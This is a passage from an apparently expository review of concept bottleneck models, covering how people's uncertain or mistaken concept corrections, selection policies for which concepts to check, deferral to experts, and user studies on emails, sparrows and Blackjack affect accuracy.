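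The researchers first simulated uncertainty by blending handwritten zeros and ones into ambiguous digits. Models had to count the ones in a set of ten digits. Models trained on definite concept labels gained much less from uncertain corrections than from certain ones. Training on moderately uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

The researchers also had to convert people's real doubt into numbers that a model could use. The annotators of the CUB bird photographs had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and accuracy after corrections sometimes depended dramatically on the number that the researchers chose for "probably". It also depended on how they distributed the doubt. Someone unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded, and accuracy suffered when the researchers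 spread the doubt over every shape.

Collins and colleagues therefore built an interface that asks for the probabilities directly. A participant sees a bird and a question about, for example, the colour of its back, selects the plausible answers, and drags a bar to give each one a probability. The researchers recruited 89 people online, and each described two birds on all 28 groups of attributes. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 descriptions, each covering one group of attributes for one bird. The models had misclassified about half of the images.

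Most participants were reasonably well calibrated: their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right. But the many correct zeros for rare answers such as "purple" made calibration look better, and a few participants were very poorly calibrated. Overall, people set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Many answers were exactly 50, where the bar started, so some of them may not reflect a judgement.

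Concept embedding models performed poorly with these entries. Some entries changed the prediction from a wrong species to the right one, while others did the opposite. This happened even when the next concept to ask about was chosen by a program that had access to the true species and every answer in advance. Models trained on uncertain labels performed better, but the problem remained.

Some of the lost benefit is unavoidable, because a person who can't see a bird's back has no information about it to give. Overwriting the model's estimate can also discard useful information. Suppose a well-calibrated detector gives streaks a probability of 0.1, and a clinician who is right 80 per cent of the time reports seeing them. If their errors are independent, her report multiplies the odds of streaks by 4, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 0.31. Replacing the detector's 0.1 with 1 ignores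 both its evidence and her own fallibility, and replacing it with 0.8 still ignores its evidence. A system could combine the two judgements, but it would need a good estimate of each person's accuracy.

Later work has focused on identifying unreliable concept values. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) describes earlier probabilistic concept models that become less certain when the relevant part of the image is hidden. This uncertainty can guide people to the concepts worth correcting. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train a model to decide when a fallible expert should supply a concept.

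A person may also know that an entry is unreliable without knowing its true value. *ReCBM* (2026) tests whether this knowledge is useful, using a model that revises its concept predictions based on a separate uncertainty score for each. The researchers reversed some predictions to create confident errors and uncertain correct ones. A program then marked wrong entries as uncertain and right ones as certain, without changing their values. Both concept and label predictions improved on three datasets, including the bird data. However, a person would not always identify the wrong entries correctly, as the program did.

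### How many concepts people can recognise

Someone who overlooks a concept can't add it to the list. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 crowdworkers for a study of explanations for a scene classifier. Those shown concept explanations had to tick the concepts present in each of ten photographs, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts such as "bed" or "sofa".

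| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s |
| Classifier's answer recovered from people's ticks | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% |

People took longer on longer lists but spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8. The first row doesn't count false ticks, so it doesn't measure people's overall accuracy.

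The last row comes closer to measuring what happens when people supply concepts to a bottleneck model. The interface used each participant's ticks to compute scores for four possible scenes, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring scene was the one the classifier had predicted. They used only photographs for which the true concepts gave the classifier's answer, so perfect ticks would have matched it every time. Because participants made mistakes, their ticks matched it about 64 per cent of the time. Participants who saw example images instead of concepts guessed the classifier's answer 60.0 per cent of the time and needed only 11.6 seconds per photograph.

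These participants filled in whole lists from scratch, whereas someone correcting a model can leave most entries alone. They also had no special training, and a dermatologist looking for streaks should do better than a crowdworker looking for a sconce. But the results cast doubt on the assumption, used in simulated corrections, that a person who checks a concept will get it right.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people how long an explanation should be, showing them how much more of the classifier's behaviour the longer ones captured. Offered 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82 per cent of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent chose 64. The researchers recommend fewer than 32, compared with the 112 that bird models usually use. They add that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer lists.

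Concepts can also be hard for models to detect. When Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from a pretrained network, the median score was 2.3 per cent for the bird concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species, on a scale that adjusts for how common each one is. People can help more when the detector is weak, provided they can recognise the concept and its labels are accurate.

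### Concepts that are matters of judgement

The disagreement condition assumes that there is a fact about whether the concept is present, but often there isn't a clear one. Skirzyński and colleagues class at least some concepts as subjective in eight of the ten most widely used datasets.

For such concepts, the label predictor has learned how the annotators used a word. One concept in the phishing study by Bogani and colleagues is "time pressure" in an email. Suppose the annotators ticked it only for explicit deadlines. A user who senses pressure in "please reply soon" may have good reason to tick it too, but the model will treat the email as if it contained a deadline. The user's accuracy then measures agreement with the annotators, and clear definitions and examples could raise it without making users more perceptive. Bogani and colleagues, who compared emails with sparrows, recommend concepts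 that are as objective as possible.

Some tasks require judgement, as when a teacher grades written answers. *REC-CBM* (2026) presents a model that grades through separate judgements on a marking rubric. When the researchers entered wrong values for the leading rubric concepts on one dataset, accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.275. Random values reduced it to 0.375. They take the drop as evidence that the grade depends on the rubric, so a teacher can change it predictably by revising a judgement. It also means that a teacher's mistakes can make the grades much less accurate, though few teachers would be wrong as consistently as the values entered in this test.

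Disagreement among annotators also affects the model before anyone corrects it. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists subjective disagreement, plain mistakes and uneven expertise as sources of wrong concept labels, which enter the bottleneck directly. It proposes correcting the most uncertain concepts first when the model is in use. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) instead changes the training loss. Its experiment added errors to the bird labels according to the annotators' own confidence, at a rate of 10 per cent for the most confident labels and 20 per cent for the next level. The new loss made the models' concept and species predictions less vulnerable to these errors.

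### Labels that are false of the photograph

On the bird data, a person who describes the photograph correctly can still be marked wrong, because the usual CUB labels describe the species rather than the individual image. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these labels with the original annotations of each image. The two agreed on only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs, and on only about 84 per cent of those that crowdworkers had marked as definite.

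They give three reasons why a crowdworker's label may differ from the species label: a feature typical of the species may be out of sight in the photograph, the bird may differ from most of its species because of its sex or plumage, or the crowdworker may have made a mistake. A careful observer would make fewer mistakes, and so might agree with the species labels somewhat more often than 82 per cent of the time. But a detector can match those labels almost perfectly by recognising the species and returning its usual attributes, without detecting the attributes themselves.

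This can reverse the comparison between person and model. Suppose a detector like those of Koh and colleagues matches the species labels 97 per cent of the time, and an honest observer matches them 82 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the observer will count as right in only about one disagreement in eight. A developer using this measure would conclude that people should almost never overrule the detector.

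Correcting an entry to match the photograph can also make the species prediction worse. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of the black tern. Most of the birds photographed have black underparts, but some have white. The model tends to identify a white-bellied bird correctly when the entry says "black", so an observer who truthfully changes it to "white" can make a correct prediction wrong. Shin and colleagues warn that people could be misclassified in the same way if a dataset included concepts such as race.

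Hidden features cause a related problem, because researchers often enter 0 for a concept that nobody can see, as if it were absent. Shin and colleagues did this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, and the species error rose to more than seven times its original level. A wing that is out of view may still be black, so the person should leave the entry alone or express uncertainty. Collins and colleagues similarly found that corrections to chest X-ray concepts worked better when findings marked as uncertain received a value above 0.

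The choice of labels also strongly affects how useful corrections appear. When Shin and colleagues set every concept to the value assigned to the bird's species, the species error fell to zero. But when Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original image annotations alone, the best one identified only 37.5 per cent of the birds. Crowdworkers' mistakes account for some of the gap, so more accurate observers should do better.

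A correction may change a score that has little to do with the feature the person inspected. Saralajew and colleagues covered the relevant part of the bird in the images, and a concept embedding model's concept scores barely changed. In models that could examine only small patches, scores for the body, wings and tail often came from the head. If the "curved beak" score reflects the species as a whole, the label predictor has learned to treat it that way, and a person who corrects the score by looking at the beak enters a value with a different meaning. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections. For their sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues avoided the most obvious mismatches by choosing photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checking the concept labels by hand.

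## Which concepts a person should be asked to check

A person who judges some concepts better than the detector still has to find them among the rest. At the pace Ramaswamy and colleagues measured on their longest lists, checking all 112 concepts in the usual bird models would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph. Much of that time would go to concepts that the detector already had right or that hardly affect the label. Developers therefore use a selection policy, a rule for choosing which concepts to ask the person about and in what order.

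### How the policies score a concept

The simplest policy picks concepts at random and mostly serves as a baseline. A small improvement is a fixed order, which the developer builds by finding the concept whose correction helps most on average in a validation set, then repeatedly adding the concept that helps most when corrected along with those already chosen. Koh and colleagues used such an order for their knee X-rays. The person checking is asked the same questions about every patient, even though the detector makes different mistakes on different X-rays.

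Other policies score the unchecked concepts separately for each case. An uncertainty policy picks the concept whose predicted probability p has the highest entropy, which means the one closest to 0.5. This ignores the label. An expected-change policy takes the label into account:

expected change = p × |P₁ − P| + (1 − p) × |P₀ − P|.

P is the current probability of the predicted label, and P₁ and P₀ are its values if the concept turns out to be present or absent, respectively. The formula uses the absolute value of each change because increases and decreases would otherwise largely cancel out.

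Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine both considerations with the cost of asking:

score = α × uncertainty + β × expected change − γ × cost.

They rescale each quantity to run from 0 to 1 and tune the weights on validation data. Concepts in the same list can require very different levels of expertise to check. In their chest X-ray data, anyone can recognise a pacemaker or other support device, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some findings need a radiologist.

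The lesion classifier from the first section shows how the policies can disagree. Suppose the detector returns 0.2 for streaks, 0.9 for dots and 0.5 for a regular network, which gives a melanoma probability of 0.34. Only a specialist can judge streaks and dots, at a cost of 1, while an assistant can judge the network at a cost of 0.4. The weights are α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 0.5. The score divides each expected change by 0.25, the largest expected change in the validation data.

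| | Streaks | Dots | Regular network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (bits) | 0.72 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Melanoma probability if present | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Melanoma probability if absent | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Expected change | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Score without cost | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Score with cost | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.74 |

The uncertainty policy picks the network, although neither answer would change the label at a cut-off of one half. The expected-change policy picks streaks, the only concept that could turn "benign" into "melanoma". Streaks also have the highest combined score when the specialist's time is ignored, but the network scores highest when that time is included. Whether choosing the network is sensible depends on γ, which sets how much accuracy the clinic will give up to save the specialist's time.

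### Accuracy for each concept checked

Choosing questions case by case is older than deep concept models. Chauhan and colleagues credit Branson and colleagues with a 2010 system that asked people about a bird's features. Its design relied on the assumption that once the species is known, the photograph gives no further information about those features. Chauhan and colleagues avoid this assumption by using the predictions of a trained bottleneck model.

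They compared their policy with random and fixed orders, with a reinforcement learning method for deciding which data to acquire, and with a program that used the true label to find the most helpful next question. That program can't be used in practice, but it gives a rough upper limit on performance. With five questions, they report gains of 5 to 10 per cent over competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. Five questions cover half of the 10 knee features, but a smaller share of the 13 chest findings and the 28 groups of bird attributes. All the answers were simulated corrections, so the results show how well the policy chooses questions when every answer is true. Shin and colleagues, who described the black tern problem, also studied in 2023 how to choose the next concept when corrections take effort to obtain.

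In the robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues selected concepts by how strongly they affect the label. The table gives the percentage of robots labelled correctly after true corrections.

| Model and concept list | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, oracle list (7 concepts) | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Plain model, discovered list (12 concepts) | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
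| Concept embedding model, oracle list | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| Concept embedding model, discovered list | 85.8 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.6 |

A single correction gave the plain model 97 per cent of the gain from correcting everything on the oracle list, and 73 per cent on the discovered list. Asking only one question will probably help less on most real tasks, because here one concept, knees, was important and the detector could barely detect it.

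These scores treat each concept separately. When a model also uses a correction to update related concepts, a question can be more useful than its direct effect on the label suggests, and a good policy would count the indirect effect too. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who enters yellow as a bird's primary colour, which should also make a yellow crown more likely.

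Reusing earlier answers can also reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, store past corrections in a memory and reapply them to similar new cases. If a detector mistakes hairs for streaks, for example, a clinician could correct this on one lesion and the system could apply the correction to similar ones. But the next hairy lesion may also have real streaks, which the reused correction would wrongly mark as absent. The system would also repeat any correction the clinician got wrong.

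### Learning when to ask a fallible expert

All the scores above assume that the person will answer correctly. A policy that favours concepts with a large effect on the label also favours those where a wrong answer does the most damage. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* instead trains each concept detector on a particular expert's past answers, so that it passes a concept to the expert when the expert is likely to judge it better than the detector would.

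Each yes/no detector gets a third possible output, "defer". The label predictor gets the same option, so the system can also hand over the final decision. In use, it works as follows:

1. Each detector outputs "yes", "no" or "defer".
2. The expert supplies a value for every deferred concept, and the system accepts it even if it is wrong.
3. The label predictor receives the combined list and either outputs a label or defers to a person.

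In the ideal loss, a wrong answer costs 1 whoever gives it, and asking the expert costs an extra λ. The best rule is therefore to defer when

the model's chance of error > the expert's chance of error + λ.

Suppose the detector has a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about streaks on a blurred lesion, and the expert has a 20 per cent chance. Asking the expert is worthwhile if λ is below 0.15, the difference between those error rates. With λ = 0, the rule is to use whichever of the two is more likely to be right in each case.

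No one knows these chances in advance, and training can't directly minimise a count of mistakes. Pugnana and colleagues therefore use a smoother loss. For one yes/no concept, it is

loss = Ψ(true value)
+ (1 − λ) × Ψ(defer), if the expert was right
+ λ × [Ψ(yes) + Ψ(no)], if the expert was wrong.

In the basic version, Ψ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to an output. The first term rewards the correct answer. The second rewards deferring on examples where the expert was right, but less so when the penalty for asking is high, and the third discourages deferring where the expert was wrong. Training therefore needs the expert's answers as well as the true ones, and most datasets don't include the expert's. The developer adds up the losses for all the concepts and the label.

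Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising this loss also minimises the ideal one, provided that the detectors and the label predictor share no trainable parameters. They therefore freeze the network that processes the image and train the parts on top of it separately. The detectors then receive no information about label errors, so a detector may defer a concept that makes no difference to the label. Chauhan and colleagues' policy has the opposite weakness, because it accounts for the label but not the expert's accuracy.

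The main experiment with experts of different skill used 1,000 artificial cases, 200 of them for testing. The table shows results for a version that could defer concepts to an expert but had to predict the label itself.

| Cost λ | Perfect expert: concepts deferred | Label accuracy | 80% expert: concepts deferred | Label accuracy | 60% expert: concepts deferred | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
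| 0 | 100% | 92.5% | 55% | 81.6% | 2% | 82.3% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 90.4% | 22% | 83.2% | 0% | 82.9% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 89.2% | 2% | 83.5% | 0% | 83.6% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 82.6% | 0% | 81.3% | 0% | 81.9% |

As the rule predicts, the detectors deferred less when the expert was less accurate and when the penalty for deferring (λ) was higher. At λ = 0.5 they stopped deferring even to a perfect expert, because a sensible yes/no detector is never wrong more than half the time.

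With free access to the 80 per cent expert, concept accuracy rose from about 84 to 88 per cent, but the labels were no more accurate than without deferral, at around 83 per cent. Only the perfect expert clearly improved the labels, and at λ = 0.2 the system still deferred to that expert on half of all concept values. An earlier version's phrase, "at the cost of deferring more to humans", describes these results better than the published abstract's claim that the models perform well by "deferring only when needed".

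Accuracy rose further when the system could also defer the label, partly because the simulated label expert was perfect. With no penalty for deferring, the system deferred every label to the expert and scored 100 per cent. With a penalty of λ = 0.15 and a concept expert who was also perfect, it predicted 81 per cent of the labels itself and reached 94.6 per cent accuracy.

Deferring the label to a person is more useful when the concept list is incomplete. Pugnana and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs with 16 concepts that cannot distinguish a deer from a cat. They used labels from real people but assumed that the concept answers were perfect. With no penalty for deferring, the system that could defer both concepts and the label reached 98.4 per cent accuracy and still labelled 82 per cent of the photographs itself. Accuracy was 90.7 per cent when it could defer only concepts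 and 91.9 per cent when it could defer only the label.

Deferring concepts brought no advantage on the bird data, where the researchers simulated the expert's answers from the original annotators' stated uncertainty. Part of the reason may be that the usual species-level labels favour the detector over an honest observer, as described in the previous section.

In one example, the system deferred five of the 112 concepts to a simulated expert for a photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass. Some of the expert's answers were wrong, but together they changed the predicted species to the correct one. In two other examples, the system deferred features that weren't visible in the photograph, such as the upper tail, and the expert got them wrong.

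### Choosing between the model, the person and both

A system that can ask a person for a label can also combine that label with the model's prediction. In *DeCoDe*, He, Zou and colleagues (2025) train a gate that uses the predicted concepts to send each case to the model alone, the person alone, or both. The person supplies a label, not individual concepts. When the gate chooses both, a small network combines the person's label with the model's prediction. The training loss adds the same penalty whenever a person takes part, whether alone or with the model.

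The gate's target for each training example depends on whose label was right. If the model was right, the target is "model alone". If only the person was right, it is "person alone", and if both were wrong, it is "both". This is a strange way to teach collaboration, because the combining network can get the right answer from two wrong labels only if it has learned which pairs of mistakes go with which answer. He and colleagues also offer a softer version that spreads the target over the three options.

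The DeCoDe experiments simulated experts by replacing between 10 and 50 per cent of the true labels with wrong ones. On datasets of birds, skin lesions and faces, DeCoDe generally balanced accuracy and human involvement better than earlier deferral methods. Its advantage was clearest when the simulated expert was unreliable. A version without the "both" option deteriorated in those conditions. On birds with 10 per cent noise, one earlier method did slightly better than DeCoDe at low levels of human involvement.

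A system may need a person even when the concepts are right. In the results on faces, the detectors were 90.7 per cent accurate on six concepts, but the model assigned only 35.3 per cent of the faces to the correct class out of 256. Six yes/no concepts allow at most 64 combinations, so even perfectly corrected concepts could not distinguish all the classes on their own.

The gate's choice is easier to inspect when its input is a list of concepts rather than the raw image. The concept-based gate also performed better on birds when people were heavily involved, though an image-based gate did slightly better when involvement was low. However, the model's own label also depends on a residual pathway that the gate does not receive as input, so the concepts cannot fully explain why a prediction is unreliable.

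### Whether the checks save work

More checks can improve accuracy and still waste time. Skirzyński and colleagues measure this for systems that label the cases they are confident about and defer the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the system labels. If a person checks |S| of the m concepts on a case, then

WorkSaved = coverage − average of |S|/m.

The test task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts records whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The board is valid only if all 27 are true. The table shows what one board contributes to WorkSaved.

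| Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Labelled without help | 1 |
| Labelled after three checks | 0.89 |
| Deferred without checks | 0 |
| Still deferred after three checks | −0.11 |
| Still deferred after all 27 checks | −1 |

The last row overstates the checking required. Someone who has checked all 27 rules already knows whether the board is valid, but the measure still adds a second full review.

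The researchers generated 1,000 boards of handwritten digits, half of them valid. Each system had to be at least 99 per cent accurate on the boards it labelled. The table gives WorkSaved in per cent when a person could check up to one, three or all concepts on each deferred board.

| Model | No checks | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharp images (50 pixels per cell)** | | | | |
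| Plain model | 79.8 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 74.5 |
| Concept embedding model | 72.5 | 73.5 | 80.5 | 86.1 |
| Probabilistic model | 79.5 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| Energy-based model | 53.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 58.0 |
| **Poor images (10 pixels per cell)** | | | | |
| Plain model | 58.8 | 63.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Concept embedding model | 36.4 | 38.3 | 41.6 | 53.4 |
| Probabilistic model | 39.6 | 40.7 | 40.5 | 26.5 |
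| Energy-based model | 34.5 | 52.7 | 54.0 | 43.4 |

A black-box network labelled less than 5 per cent of the boards at either resolution. On sharp images, allowing three checks increased WorkSaved for every concept model, but the increase was statistically significant only for the probabilistic and energy-based models. With no limit on checks, only the concept embedding model saved significantly more work than it did with no checks. Many of the averages are imprecise. For example, the plain model's average of 74.5 has a standard error of 11.9 points, so its apparent fall may be due to chance.

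Unlimited checking can be wasteful. If a system labels 80 of 100 boards, checking three concepts on each of the other 20 lowers WorkSaved by 2.2 points, so there is a net gain if the checks settle at least three boards. Checking all 27 concepts on each would lower WorkSaved by 20 points, so even if this settled every board, WorkSaved would only return to 80.

The concept embedding model avoided this because it used few of its allowed checks. The gap between its coverage and its WorkSaved implies about 3 checks per deferred board, against about 19 for the plain model. The label predictors of the other three models still had low confidence on invalid boards that broke only a few rules, and 38 to 49 per cent of these models' deferred boards stayed deferred even after full checking. One broken rule is enough for a person to reject a board, and a developer who knows this could program it directly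 instead of having the label predictor learn it.

Small detector errors also add up across 27 concepts. If each detector is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, about 24 per cent of boards contain at least one wrong concept. At an error rate of 3 per cent, 56 per cent do. The researchers saw something close to this when they blurred the images, and none of the models recovered all the lost work through corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues expect similar results in checking official forms, where one missing section can invalidate the whole document.

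### Errors that no policy flags

A selection policy uses the detector's predictions to choose which of them a person should check, so the more confident the detector is in a mistake, the less likely the person is to be asked to check it. In the lesion example, suppose the detector misses clear streaks and returns 0.02 instead of 0.2. The uncertainty falls from 0.72 to 0.14 bits, and the expected change falls from 0.17 to 0.02. Streaks drop from first to last place on expected change, although correcting the error would raise the melanoma probability from 0.25 to 0.79.

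Chauhan and colleagues reduce this problem by calibrating the detector, adjusting its probabilities to match how often concepts are present in the training data. This can correct general overconfidence. But among fifty lesions with a well-calibrated probability of 0.02, the concept will be present in about one, and calibration can't identify which. It also can't guarantee that the probabilities hold on images from another hospital.

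A deferring model may do better on mistakes that recur in training. If the streaks detector often fails on hairy skin and the expert doesn't, the loss rewards deferring on such images. But the model has no examples of a new kind of failure to learn from. A gate like DeCoDe's has a related weakness. It uses the predicted concepts, so a confident but false "no streaks" can make a case look suitable for the model alone.

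Reusing corrections can leave the detector's confident mistakes in place. If clinicians check only the concepts that the policy selects, the stored corrections cover few of these mistakes, so reapplying them improves the concepts that people were already checking and leaves the others largely unchanged.

One remedy is to let people correct any entry, including those they weren't asked to check, but then they would have to read long lists again. Another is to have them also check some concepts chosen at random. Suppose a detector confidently misses streaks on 100 of 10,000 lesions, and a clinician checks for streaks on a random one in twenty lesions. She will find about five of the missed cases. The other 95 will go uncorrected, but five similar mistakes may be enough to show the developer that the detector has a problem.

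## What people did when they could inspect and correct concepts

People who can correct concepts may ignore the controls, change entries that were right, or click to see what happens. Few researchers have measured what people do when they can edit a model's concepts. Bogani and colleagues ran the two largest experiments, with 705 participants in total. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe their two smaller experiments, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, as the first.

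### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues recruited people in the UK through an online platform. In one experiment, participants judged whether each of ten emails was legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they judged whether each of ten birds was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Participants always made the final decision themselves, in one of four conditions:

- no support, with only the email or photograph to go on;
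- label only, with the model's answer added;
- concepts shown, with the label and six boxes, blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for the others;
- concepts editable, with the same screen, except that clicking a box switched the concept on or off and updated the label.

Three of the six concepts suggested one class and three suggested the other. For example, "time pressure" suggested a fraudulent email and "reply request" a legitimate one, while a striped chest suggested a Savannah sparrow. Every participant saw eight items that the model had classified correctly and two that it had misclassified. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right. The five most accurate people in each condition received a £5 bonus.

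The researchers chose the two tasks because they differ in how familiar the material is and how easy the concepts are to judge. Most people know what emails look like but may disagree about whether one applies time pressure, whereas few can tell the sparrows apart but most can see stripes. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 74 per cent of the email entries and 90 per cent of the sparrow entries.

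| Percentage correct | No support | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

On the emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On the sparrows, both concept conditions were significantly better than no support, while the label alone was not. However, the gaps of 3 and 4 points between the concept conditions and label-only advice were not significant, so they may be due to chance rather than to the concepts.

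The effect of being able to edit is the difference between the last two columns. It was zero on the emails and 1 point on the sparrows.

### Help with right labels, less help with wrong ones

Concept corrections are meant to help most when the model is wrong. The sparrow results look quite different when split by whether the model was right or wrong.

| Percentage correct, sparrows | No support | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
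|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (8 of 10 birds) | 74 | 85 | 90 | 89 |
| Model wrong (2 of 10 birds) | about 69 | about 55 | about 50 | 60 |

The approximate figures were derived by subtraction from the rounded averages and could be off by 4 or 5 points. When the model was right, all three kinds of support raised accuracy significantly. When it was wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people who didn't, but no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference closest to significance was between no support and concepts shown (p = 0.058), and people did better with no support.

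Editable concepts raised overall accuracy by 10 points over no support. Improved accuracy on birds the model had classified correctly added about 12 points, and reduced accuracy on misclassified birds subtracted about 2. Participants gained by accepting the model's good advice, and most of that gain was available without editing concepts.

The results were more encouraging for emails that the model had misclassified. People who saw only the label were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who also saw the concepts (p = 0.047). The second group was about as accurate as people with no support. People may have trusted the label over their own judgement, then returned to their own judgement when the listed concepts looked implausible. Those who could also edit the concepts did not do significantly better than those who saw only the label.

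All the results on model errors come from a pool of only six misclassified emails and four misclassified sparrows, so one unusual photograph could have affected those results a good deal.

### The third who never clicked

Of the participants who could edit concepts, 36 per cent never did so on the emails and 35 per cent never did on the sparrows. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the sparrow analysis, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83 to 86 per cent, significantly higher than with label-only advice (p = 0.049). This is the only overall comparison in either experiment in which editable concepts beat the label alone. The same exclusion did not produce a significant difference on the emails.

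The sparrow comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who clicked may also have looked at the birds more carefully, while the label-only group still included its less careful members. The averages imply that the 30 people who never clicked scored between 75 and 80 per cent. Participants who could only read the concepts had the same information on screen and scored 82 per cent. The group of non-clickers is small, but the gap is what one would expect if the less engaged participants didn't click.

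Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have played a part but doubt that it fully explains the result, because excluding the non-editors brought no comparable improvement on the emails. Their own estimates weaken this argument, since results on the emails did improve, though by less. On the sparrows, the exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer from about 1.4 to 1.9 times the odds with label-only advice. On the emails, it raised them from about 1.15 to 1.4 times.

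A comparison within the sparrow experiment gives somewhat better evidence. Participants were right on 88 per cent of the birds for which they edited at least one concept and on 79 per cent of the others. The difference remained among people who had edited something at some point, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants and between photographs. But the analysis can't rule out that people thought harder about the birds for which they edited concepts. On the emails, accuracy was 82 per cent with edits and 83 per cent without.

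The sparrow results are also harder to interpret because exclusions were uneven across conditions. The researchers removed 196 of 551 recruits for failing an attention check. Of these, 130 were in the no-support condition, 38 saw the label only, 19 saw fixed concepts and 9 could edit concepts. The checks were instructions embedded in the on-screen text, and the researchers suggest that people with no AI output to read had stopped looking at the text. If the people who failed were careless in general, removing them left an unusually careful no-support group and made the model's benefit look smaller than it was. If they had only overlooked some text, removing them may have had little effect on accuracy. To fill the groups, the researchers also stopped assigning people completely at random after the first 400, though an analysis of those 400 alone gave the same results.

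### Whether the pairs beat the model

Both experiments fixed the model's accuracy at 80 per cent on the items shown. Participants who saw concepts scored 82 or 83 per cent, higher than both the model and the unaided participants, which meets the definition of complementary performance. Bogani and colleagues report no test of this difference. Each condition produced about 860 sparrow classifications, so the standard error from chance alone is about 1.3 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the classifications came from only 20 photographs.

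For the sparrows, 80 per cent is a fair baseline, since the model scored 81.4 per cent on its full test set. The email model scored 92.3 per cent on its test set, but the researchers selected emails that included more of its errors than a user would normally see. People who saw the concepts were right on about 87 per cent of the emails that the model got right and 68 per cent of those it got wrong. At those rates, they would score about 86 per cent on emails where the model scored 92.3 per cent. The figure could be higher, because ordinary emails would probably be easier than the selected ones and people might rely more on a model that was rarely wrong. But the email experiment doesn't show that a person would improve on this model in normal use.

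When the email model's label predictor received the dataset's own concept values, it reached only 93 per cent accuracy on the full test set, so correcting every concept would have improved the model by about 1 point at most. The sparrow model's label predictor was right on all 59 test photographs when it received the recorded concept values, so correcting the concepts could in principle have removed all of the model's errors.

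Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and use the controls. The results fit this conclusion, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that accurate corrections could repair the sparrow model but not the email model. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the two tasks differed in all of these respects at once.

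### Blackjack with two models

Furby and colleagues tested concept models on the card game Blackjack, in which a player tries to get close to 21 without going over. The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played one game alone and then 14 games with a model that suggested moves. A move counted as correct if a published strategy guide recommended it. The concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card, so anyone who knew the rules could check them.

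One model suggested the right move 98.9 per cent of the time on its test data. The other, trained on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design, was right 81.3 per cent of the time. For each model, one group of 13 people saw only the suggested move, and another also saw the concepts. A third group could edit the concepts with sliders, and a fourth had both the sliders and a heat map.

| Percentage of correct moves | Model right 98.9% of the time | Model right 81.3% of the time |
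|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Concepts shown | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Concepts editable, not edited | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Concepts editable, edited | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Editable with heat map, not edited | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Editable with heat map, edited | 83.4 | 86.6 |

Participants made the correct move 74.4 per cent of the time in the games without a model. They did better when shown the concepts than when shown only the suggested move (p = 0.042). This p-value is from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement; a two-sided test would have given about 0.08.

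Overall, people who edited made 84.7 per cent of their moves correctly, against 83.3 per cent for the rest, which is not a significant difference. The paper prints these figures the other way round, but every subgroup that edited scored above 83.3 per cent, so the labels must be swapped.

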